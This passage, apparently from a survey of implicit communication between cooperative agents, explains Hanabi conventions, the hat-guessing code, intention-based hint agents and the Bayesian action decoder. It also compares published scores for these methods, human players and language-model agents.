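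In Hanabi, Wang and colleagues report that the best ICP agents, which used a delayed map and the hat code, averaged 24.91 points, compared with 23.81 for the Simplified Action Decoder, a learning method without a prescribed code. The maximum score is 25, and the ICP agents reached it in 91% of games, compared with 41% for the Simplified Action Decoder. These results come from the best of several training runs. Wang and colleagues also describe five-card hands, but four players hold four cards each under the rules that Bard and colleagues give, so the scores are comparable only if the actual games used the standard deal.

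The hat code probably explains much of ICP's performance. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) lists a rule-based bot that uses hat guessing, improves its moves by search, and averages 24.96 points with four players. ICP's contribution is to learn what to communicate through such a code, whereas the bot's programmers had to specify this themselves.

Fixing the map in advance has drawbacks. An arbitrary map doesn't account for the literal content of the actions, although a well-chosen hint could both deliver its coded message and point to a useful card. Wang and colleagues tested this by shuffling the Hanabi map in six ways, keeping the message policy fixed and retraining the action policy. Performance varied, and some shuffles improved it. With ICP, agents also lose any information they could have conveyed by convention through plays and discards. A newcomer without the map can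 read only the literal content, and a task without suitable scouting actions needs another method.

Passing gradients through the messages also required fresh games for every update, and training on Hanabi took about 150 hours, compared with about 20 for methods that could reuse old games.

### A spectrum or a sharp line

ICP is hard to classify, since its scouting actions work like messages but still use up turns and tokens. Sokota and colleagues' framework places such cases on a scale according to how much the team gives up to communicate. In one of their examples, a sender has to convey one of two equally likely messages by choosing among actions worth 4, 3 and 0 points, and the team earns another ζ points if the receiver guesses the message correctly. If the sender always takes the best action, the receiver can only guess, and the team averages 4 + ζ/2. If the sender uses the 4-point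 action for one message and the 3-point action for the other, the team averages 3.5 + ζ. Signaling therefore gives the higher average when ζ exceeds 1. If all the actions were worth the same, the team would lose no points by signaling, and the game would be ordinary cheap talk.

Grupen, Lee and Selman (2022), in *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, also argue that communication falls on a spectrum, using examples from animals. Chimpanzees have a varied set of calls, some reef fish shake their bodies to signal to partners, and wolves adjust their formation to one another's positions as they hunt. But they draw a sharp distinction between artificial agents with a message channel, which receive their partner's message as an extra input, and those without one, which see only positions.

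Chen and Gunduz (2025) distinguish explicit from implicit channels by function. An explicit channel is a system dedicated solely to communication, while an implicit one has another primary purpose. By this definition a radio is explicit and a motor is implicit, but a Hanabi hint is harder to classify because it exists to inform and also uses up a shared resource.

Treating actions and messages as points on a spectrum is more useful for deciding whether a signal is worth sending, because that depends on what the agent gives up to send it. When choosing a training method, it helps more to draw a sharp line between the two, because a separate message input gives gradients a path that an ordinary action lacks.

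### Conditions that favor each choice

A message channel is the better default when the link is reliable and fast, when the information is detailed, or when no useful action would reveal it. It is also easier to train and usually easier to inspect.

Actions are a better choice than messages when there is no dependable link, or when the partner is already watching and needs only a little information. In Grupen and colleagues' simulations, pursuers that could see only one another's positions learned to catch an evader that moved twice as fast as they did. They exchanged at most 0.375 bits per step on average, as measured by how much each pursuer's position influenced the others. Actions are most suitable when several of them serve the task about equally well, because the agent can then choose among them with little effect on the task. When the partner is a person, the choice also depends on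 how people respond to movement compared with lights, text or speech.

A team with a narrow or noisy link should use both actions and messages, but to convey different information. Grover and Sahai illustrate this with a version of Witsenhausen's problem in which the state is a five-digit binary number. The first controller sees the state exactly and can alter it, but incurs a penalty for doing so. The second controller has to cancel the state out, but sees it through noise that scrambles the last three digits. A link between them carries two bits. Sending the first two digits would waste the link, since the second controller can already read them. The first controller should instead send the third and fourth digits and use its action to set the fifth to zero. The second controller then knows all five digits.

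## Writing conventions by hand: hints in Hanabi

One way to give actions a meaning is to write it down in advance, as both players and programmers have done for Hanabi. One long and detailed system comes from the H-Group, an online community that formed in February 2016. According to its *About* page, members agree on their conventions before a game starts and began documenting them as the list grew.

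### Play hints and save hints

The H-Group allows only two types of hint. A play hint means "play this card", and a save hint means "keep this card for later". Under H-Group's *The Two Types of Clues*, a player who can give neither must discard. This makes the absence of a hint informative too. If Ann could have saved the card that Ben is about to discard but didn't, he can usually assume the team can spare it.

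A hint often points to several cards, so players need a rule for which one it is about. They add new cards on the left of the hand and normally discard the oldest card that no hint has pointed to, which the H-Group calls the chop. According to the H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet*, a hint that points to the chop is about the chop. Any other hint is normally about the leftmost card it points to that no earlier hint has pointed to.

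Suppose Ann says "red" on the first turn and points only to Ben's newest card. Under the rules alone, it could be any red card, and only three of the ten red cards are 1s. But players can save only a card on the chop, so this must be a play hint, and only a 1 is playable on the first turn. Ben concludes that he has the red 1. H-Group's *Card Notes* uses this example to separate "explicit" from "implicit" information, which is close to separating a hint's literal content from what a convention adds.

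H-Group's *Save Clues* limits saves to 5s, 2s whose other copy is not visible, and cards whose other copies are all in the discard pile. Some hints still have two possible meanings. In one H-Group example, Ann hints "blue" on Ben's chop when the blue 2 is playable and a blue 4 is in the discard pile. She could be asking him to play a blue 2 or save the last blue 4, so he holds the card until he knows which it is.

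### Prompts and finesses

A play hint can also point to a card that isn't playable yet. The player giving the hint is then promising that the team holds every card that has to come before it, and whoever has those cards should play them. To find such a card, a player looks first among the cards that earlier hints have pointed to and plays the leftmost one that could fit, which is called a prompt. If none could fit, the player plays the leftmost card that no hint has pointed to, which is called a finesse.

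In one example, the red stack is at 1, and Ben has two 2s whose color he doesn't know. Ann says "red" to Cathy, pointing to a red 3 on Cathy's chop. In the H-Group system, this is a prompt for Ben to play his leftmost 2, unless the other red 3 is in the discard pile. In that case, Ann is saving Cathy's card, and Ben should do nothing.

The following example, adapted from H-Group's *The Finesse*, shows a finesse. Ann, Ben and Cathy play in that order, and the red stack is at 2. Ben's newest card is the red 3, and no hint has pointed to any of his cards. Cathy has a red 4 that is not on her chop.

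1. Ann says "red" to Cathy and points only to the red 4.
2. Ben sees that the red 4 is not playable. It isn't on Cathy's chop, so Ann cannot be saving it. She must be promising that somebody has the red 3. Ben doesn't see it in Cathy's hand, so he must have it himself. He has no hinted cards to try first, so he plays his leftmost card, and it is the red 3.
3. Cathy had assumed that her own card was the red 3. When she sees Ben play that card without having received a hint, she realizes that hers is the red 4, and she plays it.

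Ann has used one token to get two cards played, although her hint was not literally about Ben's hand. For this to work, Ben must assume that Ann has not made a mistake and that she uses the same order as he does for choosing a card. Cathy must assume that Ben played because of the hint. Ann must expect both of them to reason this way. She also has to check the hints Ben has already received, because if he has a hinted card that could be the red 3, he will play that one first.

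Bard and colleagues argue that players could work out a finesse without prior agreement, just by assuming that a strange hint must have a useful purpose. Ben could infer from this that he has the red 3, but not where it is in his hand, so the players still need a convention for the position. Chen (2023), in *the depth of hanabi*, recalls that casual players at a summer math camp had little strategy but already used some form of finesse, though someone may have taught it to them.

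The choice of position is arbitrary, and groups differ. In another published system, *Level 2* describes a prompt in which the player uses the rightmost matching card. If the blue stack is at 1 and Ann identifies one of Ben's cards as the blue 3, Ben should play the rightmost of his other blue cards as the blue 2. A partner following the H-Group's order would play the leftmost.

New conventions can make existing ones less certain. The H-Group also permits a bluff, in which Ann gives the same "red" hint when Ben's leftmost card is, say, a playable blue 1. Ben plays it, expecting the red 3. Cathy sees a blue card instead and knows not to play her own yet. Once a group allows bluffs, a player in Ben's position knows his card is playable but not which card it is. The H-Group therefore restricts bluffs to the player who acts next, and usually to hints about a card that is one step away from playable.

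The system also gives meanings to plays and discards. Late in the game, when most cards are useless, a player can discard from an unexpected position to tell a teammate that the teammate's card in the same position is playable. People also rely on indirect hints, and *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) found that people used them more effectively than trained agents did.

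### The hat-guessing code

A finesse gets two players to act on one hint. In *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display*, Cox, De Silva and colleagues (2015) designed a code for five players in which one hint gives each of the four teammates a separate instruction. Like the code that Wang and colleagues' agents used, it comes from hat-guessing puzzles.

The simpler version, the recommendation strategy, uses a fixed list of priorities to assign each hand a number from 0 to 7. A playable 5 comes first, then the lowest playable card, then a useless card to discard, and so on. All players apply the same list, so they agree on the number for any hand they can see. The player giving the hint adds up her four teammates' numbers, again keeps only the remainder after division by 8, and communicates it by choosing whom to hint and whether to name a rank or a color.

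| Number | As a recommendation | As a total sent by a hint |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | Play card 1, 2, 3 or 4 | Name a rank to teammate 1, 2, 3 or 4 |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | Discard card 1, 2, 3 or 4 | Name a color to teammate 1, 2, 3 or 4 |

Card 1 is the oldest, and teammates are numbered clockwise from the player giving the hint. Every hand contains some rank and some color, so all eight kinds of hint are always possible.

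Suppose Ann's teammates Ben, Cathy, Dan and Eve have hands worth 0, 4, 0 and 2. The total is 6, so Ann tells teammate 3, Dan, about any one of his colors. Cathy sees the hands worth 0, 0 and 2, subtracts 2 from 6 and gets 4, so she should discard her oldest card. Eve sees 0, 4 and 0, subtracts 4 and gets 2, so she should play her third card. Ben and Dan each subtract 6 and get 0, so each should play his oldest card.

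The recommendations are based on the game as it stood when Ann gave the hint. If Ben and Dan each hold a copy of the red 2, both receive a recommendation to play it, and Dan's play fails. Players therefore follow a recommendation to play only if the team has played no cards since the hint, or has played one and made fewer than two errors in the game. In a million simulated games, the team often made two errors but never a third, and it averaged 23.00 points.

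The more complicated information strategy uses the numbers to identify cards. For each hand, the players work out from public information which card is most likely to be playable and list what it could be. They divide the list into eight groups, and the player's number identifies the group that contains the card. For example, if a card has 16 possible identities, three of them useless, those three form one group. Six of the remaining 13 get a group each, and the last seven share the eighth. A second hint about the same card always identifies it, unless it is useless. This strategy made no errors and averaged 24.68 points, with a perfect score in 76% of games. Players who cheated by looking at their own cards, but chose actions by the same rules, averaged 24.87.

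The code is so effective with five players because one hint gives each of the four teammates a different three bits, or 12 bits per token. With *n* players there are 2(*n* − 1) kinds of hint, because Ann can name a rank or a color to each teammate. With three players there are four kinds, so each of the two teammates gets two bits. With two players there are only two kinds, so the one teammate gets one bit.

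Ann could send Ben more information by giving each color and rank its own meaning, but he may not have a card of the color or rank she needs to name. *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (2019) notes that when Bouzy extended the code to other team sizes in 2017, he had to drop the rule against hints that match no cards. Foerster and colleagues wrote that such codes "essentially solve" the five-player game, but they reported a score of only 17.8 points for Bouzy's work with two players.

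### Agents that choose hints by their effect

With the hat code, a hint's literal content has little to do with its message, so the hints would baffle a person who doesn't know the code. Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba (2017), in *An Intentional AI for Hanabi*, designed an agent for two-player games with people. They relied on two of the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, that contributions should be relevant and clear.

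Their baseline, Outer, follows an earlier strategy by Hirotaka Osawa. It plays a card it knows is playable, or else discards one it knows is useless. If it has neither, it gives a hint when it can and otherwise discards. Each hint must tell the partner something new. If Ben has four red cards and none is playable, the hint "red" gives him new information, but he is likely to think that Outer wants him to play one.

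Intentional uses the same outline but chooses hints by the action the person should take. It labels each of the person's cards "play", "discard", "may discard" or "keep", then simulates every legal hint. It predicts that the person will play any hinted card that could be playable, discard any other hinted card that could be expendable, and keep the rest. It rejects any hint that would lead the person to play the wrong card or discard one they should keep. A hint scores three points for each correct play, two for each useless card discarded and one for each expendable card discarded. The agent gives the hint with the highest score, provided that score is positive.

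Suppose no cards are on the stacks and Ben has a red 1, a red 4, a blue 1, a green 3 and a white 5. Intentional rejects "red" because Ben might play the red 4. The hint "blue" would get one card played and score three. The hint "1" points to both playable cards and scores six, so Intentional gives it.

This method requires no agreed code, but it rules out some efficient hints. Intentional assumes that people act only on the cards a hint points to, so it would never use "red" to mean "play your newest card" when that card isn't red. It also does not assume that people share an order for choosing between equally plausible cards.

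The Intentional agent changes how hints are given. Fukushima and colleagues explain that the third agent, Full, also treats the hints it receives as signals to play or discard. A person can therefore hint "red" to get Full to play a card without first identifying its rank.

Eger and colleagues tested their agents with 224 people and found that the intentional design scored higher than Outer. *Intentional AI for Hanabi*, a shorter account of the project, adds that the two scored about the same when paired with another AI agent, so the advantage evidently depended on how people interpreted hints. People's plays also failed less often with Intentional and Full than with Outer. However, Foerster and colleagues note that no agent in this study averaged more than 15 points with people. Eger and colleagues expect two people to score between 15 and 20 in their first game together.

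Liang and colleagues tested a similar idea in 2019 with an agent based on implicature, what a speaker implies without saying it. According to Fukushima and colleagues, the study collected 246 completed surveys. Of the people paired with this agent, 41% thought their teammate was human, compared with 24% for an entropy-based baseline. This suggests that hints with an evident purpose seem more human, though seeming human does not necessarily make an agent a better teammate.

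### Efficiency, learning and mistakes

Bard and colleagues compared several hand-written bots under strict scoring. SmartBot and FireFlower use conventions similar to those of human players. HatBot uses Cox and colleagues' recommendation strategy, and WTFWThat uses a variant of the information strategy that works with any number of players.

| Average score | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
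|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | 22.99 | 23.12 | 22.19 | 20.25 |
| FireFlower | 22.56 | 21.05 | 21.78 | – |
| HatBot | – | – | – | 22.56 |
| WTFWThat | 19.45 | 24.20 | 24.83 | 24.89 |

The hat code is less efficient than humanlike conventions with two players but more efficient with three or more. The table probably understates what humanlike conventions can achieve, since Bard and colleagues say experienced human teams are generally considered stronger than bots that use these conventions.

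People can start using the H-Group's system fairly quickly. H-Group's *The Beginner's Guide* is meant to take 60 minutes, although the full system has dozens of further conventions and exceptions. Playing it well also takes continual bookkeeping. The group's website records the literal content of hints, but players are supposed to write notes on everybody's cards about what the hints implied. Cox and colleagues think that people could use the recommendation strategy after a little practice. Bard and colleagues call it unintuitive but agree that people could learn it. The information strategy requires too much bookkeeping for people to use. Intentional's partners don't have to learn anything beyond the rules.

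A mistake in the hat code can mislead the whole team. If Ann misjudges Cathy's hand as 5 instead of 4, her total becomes 7, and all four teammates get a number that is one too high. As a result, Ben and Dan are told to play their second card instead of their first, Cathy to discard the wrong card, and Eve to play her fourth card instead of her third. If only Eve makes the mistake, only she gets the wrong instruction. A mistake can last longer with the information strategy, because players interpret later hints using what they concluded from earlier ones, whereas each hint in the recommendation strategy starts afresh from the visible cards.

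In the finesse, if Ben fails to recognize the signal and discards, Cathy still believes she has the red 3. She will probably play her card, which is actually the red 4, and the team will lose a life and one of its two red 4s. This is why the H-Group tells a player in Ben's position to play at once, even when he has something else important to do. But Ben can see Cathy's card, so even if he misses the message about his own hand, he may notice the danger and correct her mistake with a hint that literally tells her the card is a 4.

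Bots that rely on conventions can have more trouble recovering. SmartBot assumes that its partners follow the same policy as it does, and Bard and colleagues found that a partner who doesn't can lead it to rule out every possible card for a position in its hand. Intentional is less vulnerable to this because it chooses afresh each turn what to get the person to do. But if Ben ignores a hint, Intentional can't repeat it, because it rejects hints that add no literal information.

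## Inferring private information from a partner's action: the Bayesian action decoder

A player who knows exactly how a partner chooses actions can calculate what a hint means instead of relying on agreed conventions, and can do the same for a play or a discard. Foerster and colleagues designed the Bayesian action decoder (BAD), a method for training agents that make this calculation after every turn. Their agents were the ones that settled on "red" as a signal to play the newest card.

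### What an action rules out

Suppose Ann holds one of three cards, X, Y or Z, and only she can see it. Ben gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. He knows her policy, which is to take action *a* with X and action *b* with Y or Z. When Ann takes action *b*, Ben can rule out X. She takes *b* with either of the other cards, so the probabilities of Y and Z stay in the ratio 3 to 2 and rise to 0.6 and 0.4. Ben's uncertainty falls from 1.49 bits to 0.97.

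Now suppose Ann's policy is to take action *a* with Y as well. If she takes *b*, Ben knows for certain that she has Z. If she takes *a*, which used to identify X, he assigns probabilities of 0.625 to X and 0.375 to Y. Ann still does the same thing with Z, but *b* now means something different because she has changed what she does with Y. The meaning of an action therefore depends on what the actor would have done with cards she doesn't hold.

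The second policy makes *b* more informative but conveys less on average. Under the first policy, the two actions are equally likely and Ben learns one bit per turn. Under the second, Ann takes *a* 80% of the time, and he learns about 0.72 bits.

Random behavior weakens these inferences, and agents that learn by trial and error have to try actions that do not look best. If Ann follows her first policy but chooses between *a* and *b* at random one turn in five, then seeing *b* leaves Ben with probabilities of 0.10, 0.54 and 0.36. His uncertainty is 1.34 bits, so he has learned much less than the 0.51 bits he would have learned from a predictable partner. *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes this as a conflict specific to learning in teams, because an agent has to explore to improve, but exploring makes its actions less informative to its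 teammates.

### A belief that everyone can compute

To interpret Ann's hint in Hanabi, Ben has to consider what she believed. She chose the hint by considering what he would believe, which depends on what he thinks she believes, and so on. Some formal models represent these nested beliefs explicitly, but Foerster and colleagues note that the computation is often intractable.

BAD avoids the layers by using a public belief, which is the probability distribution over everyone's private information that any observer can compute from public events. In Hanabi, the public events are the plays, discards and hints, so the public belief is what a spectator who can see neither hand would believe about both. Ann and Ben run the same calculation on the same events and get the same result, so neither has to guess the other's public belief.

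*Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues, 2021) defines public knowledge as the part of common knowledge that players learn through open announcements. Working out the rest can take a lot of computation, so a public belief is easier to compute than everything the players commonly know.

However, players who acted only on the public belief would ignore the cards they alone can see. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis had already addressed this problem for control theory in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012). They pointed out that controllers with private information cannot predict one another's actions exactly, but can know the exact rule each one uses to turn its private information into an action. An imaginary coordinator who sees only public information could therefore choose the rules.

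Foerster and colleagues call such a rule a partial policy. It maps each private observation a player might have at this moment to an action. "Take *a* with X and *b* with Y or Z" is one of the eight partial policies in the three-card example. The coordinator, which they call the public agent, picks a partial policy without seeing Ann's card, and Ann then applies it to her card. The players don't need a separate coordinator during the game. As Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues explain, each player can run an identical copy of it, and the copies will pick the same partial policies because they receive the same public information.

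A turn then has three steps:

1. Every player's copy of the public agent takes the current public belief and the visible state of the game, and picks the same partial policy for the player whose turn it is.
2. That player applies the partial policy to what she privately sees and takes the resulting action.
3. Everyone rules out the private observations that would have led to a different action, and rescales the remaining probabilities.

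If *f* is a possible private observation, B(*f*) its probability under the public belief, π̂ the partial policy and *u* the action that Ann took, the update is

P(f | u, B, π̂) ∝ 1[π̂(f) = u] × B(f)

The bracketed term equals 1 if the partial policy assigns action *u* to observation *f*, and 0 otherwise. In Hanabi, *f* is Ben's hand, which Ann can see. Players also update on the literal content of a hint and on any card that a play or discard reveals.

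This turns the team's problem into a decision process with a single decision-maker, which Foerster and colleagues call the public belief Markov decision process. Its state is the public belief together with the public features of the game, and its actions are partial policies. The reward for a partial policy is its average reward over the private observations that are still possible, weighted by the public belief. The next state depends on the whole map, including its entries for hands that Ben does not have. A learner that considers changing what Ann does with Y therefore also accounts for how the change affects the meaning of *b*.

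### Exploring together with a shared random seed

The public agent still has to try different partial policies during training. Its neural network takes the public information and one possible private observation, and gives a probability for each action. If Ann privately sampled her action from these probabilities, Ben would know only the probabilities and would learn less from her action, as he did when she acted randomly one turn in five.

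BAD agents avoid this by agreeing on a random seed before the game, so their random number generators produce the same draws. Suppose the network gives *b* a 60% chance for card Y. Both players use the same random number to decide whether Y maps to *a* or *b* this turn, and they do the same for X and Z. Both then know the same partial policy, with one definite action for each card. Ann can try a rule she has never used before, and Ben will decode it correctly the first time.

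### Approximations for Hanabi

An exact version of this method is feasible only in very small games. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (Fickinger, Hu and colleagues, 2021) estimates that a Hanabi player might need to consider up to about 10 million possible histories for a partner. With 20 actions for each of 10 million private observations, there would be 20^10,000,000 partial policies, a number about 13 million digits long.

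BAD avoids listing every possible partial policy by treating the choices for different private observations as independent. The probability of a partial policy is then the product of the probabilities of its entries, and the network needs to produce only the entries requested.

The public belief needs a similar simplification, because there are far too many possible pairs of hands to store a probability for each. BAD stores a separate probability distribution for each of the ten cards, which takes about 250 numbers. Foerster and colleagues call this a factorized belief. It treats the cards as independent, although they are not. If one player has the only red 5, for example, the other cannot have it.

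To update a factorized belief, the agents sample possible hands from it and check which action the partial policy would choose for each. Suppose Ann says "red". If Ben's newest card is a red 1 in 120 of the samples, and the partial policy has Ann say "red" in 96 of them, the agents multiply the probability of a red 1 by 0.8. If the card is a green 4 in 100 samples, and the policy has her say "red" in only two of them, they multiply that probability by 0.02. These factors accumulate from turn to turn. Foerster and colleagues used 3,000 sampled hands per update in training and 20,000 in the final tests. Sampling each card separately can produce impossible hands, so in training they drew 15,000 hands and kept the first 3,000 legal ones.

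The agents then correct the ten distributions for consistency with one another. For card position *i* and identity *f*, each round of the correction computes

B_new(f, i) ∝ [C(f) − Σ B_old(f, j)] × H(f, i) × L(f, i)

C(*f*) is the number of copies of *f* that are not publicly visible, and the sum covers every other position *j*. H is 1 if the hints allow *f* in position *i* and 0 if they don't. L is the accumulated factor from past actions. In effect, the formula counts for each position only the copies that the other positions are not expected to hold.

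For example, suppose that, late in a game, spectators can account for every card except a red 4, a red 5 and a blue 5. Ann and Ben each hold one of these cards, and the third is in the deck. Hints have shown that Ann's card is a 5 and Ben's is red. If the earlier actions carried no further information, simple counting gives each player a 50% chance of having the red 5. The first round of correction subtracts half a copy of the red 5 from the cards available to each player, which lowers the probability to 33%. The next two rounds give 40% and 37.5%, and the probability eventually settles at about 38%.

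The correct answer is 33%, because there are three equally likely arrangements and Ann has the red 5 in only one of them. The error comes from a shortcut that Foerster and colleagues acknowledge. Their formula averages over what the other positions might hold and then rescales. Rescaling separately for each possibility before averaging would be more accurate but intractable in the full game. They ran 100 rounds of the correction and, for stability, mixed the result with a 1% share of a belief that used only card counts and the literal content of hints.

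### A matrix game that rewards a code

Foerster and colleagues first tested BAD on a game small enough for exact beliefs. Ann and Ben each receive card 1 or card 2 at random and see only their own. Ann chooses A, B or C. Ben sees her choice and answers with *a*, *b* or *c*. Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues give the payoffs in full:

| Ann's card and action | Ben has card 1 | Ben has card 2 |
|---|---|---|
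| Card 1, action A or C | 10 for *a*, otherwise 0 | 10 for *c*, otherwise 0 |
| Card 2, action A | 10 for *c*, otherwise 0 | 10 for *a*, otherwise 0 |
| Card 2, action C | always 0 | 10 for *a*, otherwise 0 |
| Either card, action B | 8 for *b*, otherwise 4 | 8 for *b*, otherwise 4 |

If Ann always chooses B, the team can earn 8 points without communicating. The team can earn 10 every time only if Ben knows Ann's card. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) show in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that the only code that achieves this is for Ann to choose C with card 1 and A with card 2. The reverse code fails when Ann has card 2 and Ben has card 1, so it averages 7.5 points, which is worse than not communicating.

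Trial and error tends to lead the players away from the code. If Ben answers at random, B earns about 5.3 points on average and no other action earns more than 3.3. So Ann learns to choose B, Ben learns to answer *b*, and he gets no practice at interpreting A and C. To do better, both players would have to change together.

BAD clearly outperformed an ordinary policy-gradient method, which makes an agent's actions more likely when they lead to higher rewards. Foerster and colleagues also tried reinforcing what the partial policy would have done with the card Ann did not have, but this improved performance little. *Learning to Communicate Implicitly By Actions* (2018) reports similar performance on this game for another method that trains agents to model their partners' private information.

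BAD did better than its baseline here but did not necessarily solve the game. Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues write that it cannot, and attribute this to the approximations that let it handle Hanabi. The beliefs in this experiment were exact, so the likely cause is how BAD represents its choice of partial policy. When the entries are independent, gradient training may stop at a policy that no small change improves, even though a larger change would.

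The public belief process itself seems sound. Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues ran a simple table-based learning method on it and consistently solved this game and five others of similar size. None of the five methods that let each agent learn from its own observations solved more than four of the six. The same team designed an algorithm that generates and evaluates 10,000 candidate partial policies at each decision. In a simplified version of bridge, where a bid both describes a player's hand and helps set the contract, the algorithm found an optimal policy in 18 of 32 runs, while the five comparison methods never did. But it cannot handle a game as large as two-player Hanabi.

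### Hanabi results in 2019

BAD set a new record for two-player Hanabi. Foerster and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, picked the best one over 10,000 games, and tested it on 100,000 new games. The scores below use partial scoring.

| Agent | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| SmartBot (hand-written) | 23.09 | 29.5% |
| FireFlower (hand-written) | 23.37 | 52.6% |
| Recurrent network with basic card counts | 23.622 | 36.5% |
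| Recurrent network with corrected card counts | 23.919 | 47.5% |
| BAD | 24.174 | 58.6% |

Under strict scoring, the same BAD agent averaged 23.917 points, although it had not trained under that rule.

The best earlier published learning agents scored about nine points less than BAD. The Bayesian update cannot explain most of this gap, because the two recurrent networks, which have a memory but no explicit model of their partner's reasoning, scored within 0.6 points of BAD. The fairest comparison is with the second network, which received card counts with the same consistency correction. BAD lost 0.83 points per game, about a quarter fewer than that network's 1.08. It also needed fewer training steps, 16.3 billion compared with 21.1 billion, though each step included the extra work of sampling hands.

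Foerster and colleagues also measured how much information the agents' conventions conveyed. They compared several beliefs by the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that a belief gave to the actual card. Including inferences from actions reduced this average far more than the consistency correction did. They describe the result both as 40% less uncertainty than in beliefs based on literal content and as about 40% of the information coming through conventions.

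These two statements are not equivalent. If literal content reduces a card's uncertainty from 4.6 bits to 2, and conventions reduce it further to 1.2, then conventions have cut the remaining uncertainty by 40% but supplied only 24% of the information the player gained (0.8 of 3.4 bits). The first description fits the measurement more directly.

Some of the conventions are easy to see in the agents' games. After a hint of "red" or "yellow", the partner next played the newest card more than 80% of the time. After "white" or "blue", the partner discarded the newest card more than 25% of the time. All the strongest agents that Foerster and colleagues studied used two colors to signal that the partner should play the newest card, although not necessarily the same two.

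David Wu, who wrote FireFlower, examined some of BAD's games and its beliefs and found more conventions. The agents normally discarded their newest card, whereas players who follow the H-Group's conventions discard their oldest. A "green" hint seemed to warn that the newest card was dangerous to discard, at least when the hint did not point to that card. The agents gave such warnings so reliably that almost any other action signaled that the card was safe. When "red" and "yellow" would both work, the choice between them often conveyed other useful information.

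Wu thought the conventions were very efficient early in the game but noticed mistakes near the end. In one nearly won game, an agent gave a hint that mainly made its partner's belief about a card less accurate, and the partner then discarded a useful 4. Wu suggested that training had done less to correct such mistakes because they rarely lost the agents many points. His analysis covers only a few games, but it shows that inferences that look exact are useful only if the policy they rely on is good.

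### What the method assumes

Ben must know Ann's policy. Suppose that in the three-card example she has switched to taking *a* with Y, but he still assumes the old rule. When she takes *b*, he gives Y a probability of 0.6, although she has Z. When she takes *a*, he becomes certain that she has X, although there is a 37.5% chance that she has Y. The second error is worse because he has set the probability of Y to zero, and no later multiplication can raise it. BAD offers some protection against this by mixing in a 1% share of a belief without conventions.

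Unlike agents that trained together, agents that trained separately may not know one another's policies. Hayler and colleagues modified the matrix game so that card 2 with action C can also earn 10 points, whichever card Ben has. The team then has two equally good codes, and if the players use different ones, they score zero every time. Action B still guarantees 8 points if Ben answers sensibly. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) describes the same failure between separately trained agents in larger games, including Hanabi.

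Knowing the policy also takes a lot of computation if agents plan during the game. When Ann searches for a better action than the one her trained policy gives, Ben has to reproduce her search to interpret her action. Fickinger and colleagues explain that he doesn't know everything she has seen, so he would have to repeat the search for each history she might have observed.

The players also need the same public information, and each needs to know that the other has it. If Ben misses one of Ann's discards, his public belief will differ from hers. Their copies of the public agent may then choose different partial policies, in which case Ben will misinterpret later actions even when he sees them. Every action in Hanabi is visible, but two robots with partly blocked cameras could miss each other's actions. The simplified action decoder, a successor to BAD that Foerster helped to develop, does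 not use an explicit public belief, partly because of this requirement and partly because a programmer has to build knowledge of the game's rules into BAD's belief calculation.

The shared seed matters whenever the policy is random. Without it, Ben can average over Ann's possible choices, as he did when she acted randomly one turn in five, but he learns less. If he wrongly believes they share a seed, he will decode her actions with a partial policy she isn't using. In the final Hanabi tests, BAD nearly always took the action its network rated highest, so randomness in choosing actions mattered much less than in training. The players would still have needed to sample the same hands, or their public beliefs would have differed.

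### Two-player scores since 2019

Later agents have improved on BAD mostly by planning during the game. According to *Learned Belief Search* (2021), the simplified action decoder outperformed BAD, and a search method called SPARTA then improved on the simplified action decoder. Before each move, a SPARTA agent samples hands consistent with what it knows and simulates the rest of the game after each possible action. It departs from its trained policy only if another action does better by a set margin.

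| Two-player self-play | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| BAD (2019) | 24.174 | 58.6% |
| Fickinger and colleagues' trained policy, without search (2021) | 24.23 | 63.2% |
| The same policy with SPARTA for both players | 24.61 | 75.5% |
| The same policy with Fickinger and colleagues' search for both players | 24.62 | 75.9% |
| Ataraxos (2025) | 24.654 | 77.5% |

Fickinger and colleagues' method samples possible hands from the public belief, briefly retrains the policy for the current position, and gives both players the new policy if it scores better. It can therefore find pairs of moves that help only if both players change what they do. The benefit was clearer in a harder version of Hanabi with two hint tokens instead of eight, where the method raised the share of perfect games from 17.5% to 31.0%, while SPARTA reached 26.9%. But each move took about 180 seconds. In principle,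 each player could have run the search using public information, but the researchers ran it once and shared the result.

The current record belongs to Ataraxos, which Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues built for the board game Stratego and adapted to Hanabi. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), they argue that methods based on public information require too much computation as the amount of hidden information grows. Ataraxos instead takes what one player knows and predicts the rest with a neural network, trained on games where the hidden information was available. It then samples from these predictions, simulates the possible actions and adjusts its policy before choosing an action.

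Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues describe the improvement over earlier work as statistically significant. For two players, however, the averages reported in the two papers differ by only about one standard error. The reduction in computation is clearer, since Ataraxos needed about a hundredth as much as the previous best method. Scores also have little room to improve, since Foerster and colleagues give 24.9 points as the best known average for players who cheat by looking at their own cards.

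Ataraxos averaged 24.863 points with three players, 24.852 with four and 24.410 with five. The five-player result is below the 24.89 points of the hat-guessing bot WTFWThat. Learned conventions have their clearest advantage with two players.

Language-model agents are much weaker at Hanabi. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), the best models reached the lower quartile of human scores, but not the median, when they played with copies of themselves. The human scores came from 80,699 games with two to five players. The comparison used o3 and Grok 3 Mini, which their developers have since replaced with stronger models. Hayler and colleagues report that the strongest language-model agents in a recent benchmark score around 15 points, even with partial scoring and extra code that makes deductions for them. Experienced human players score 20 or more.

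## Letting signals emerge from joint training

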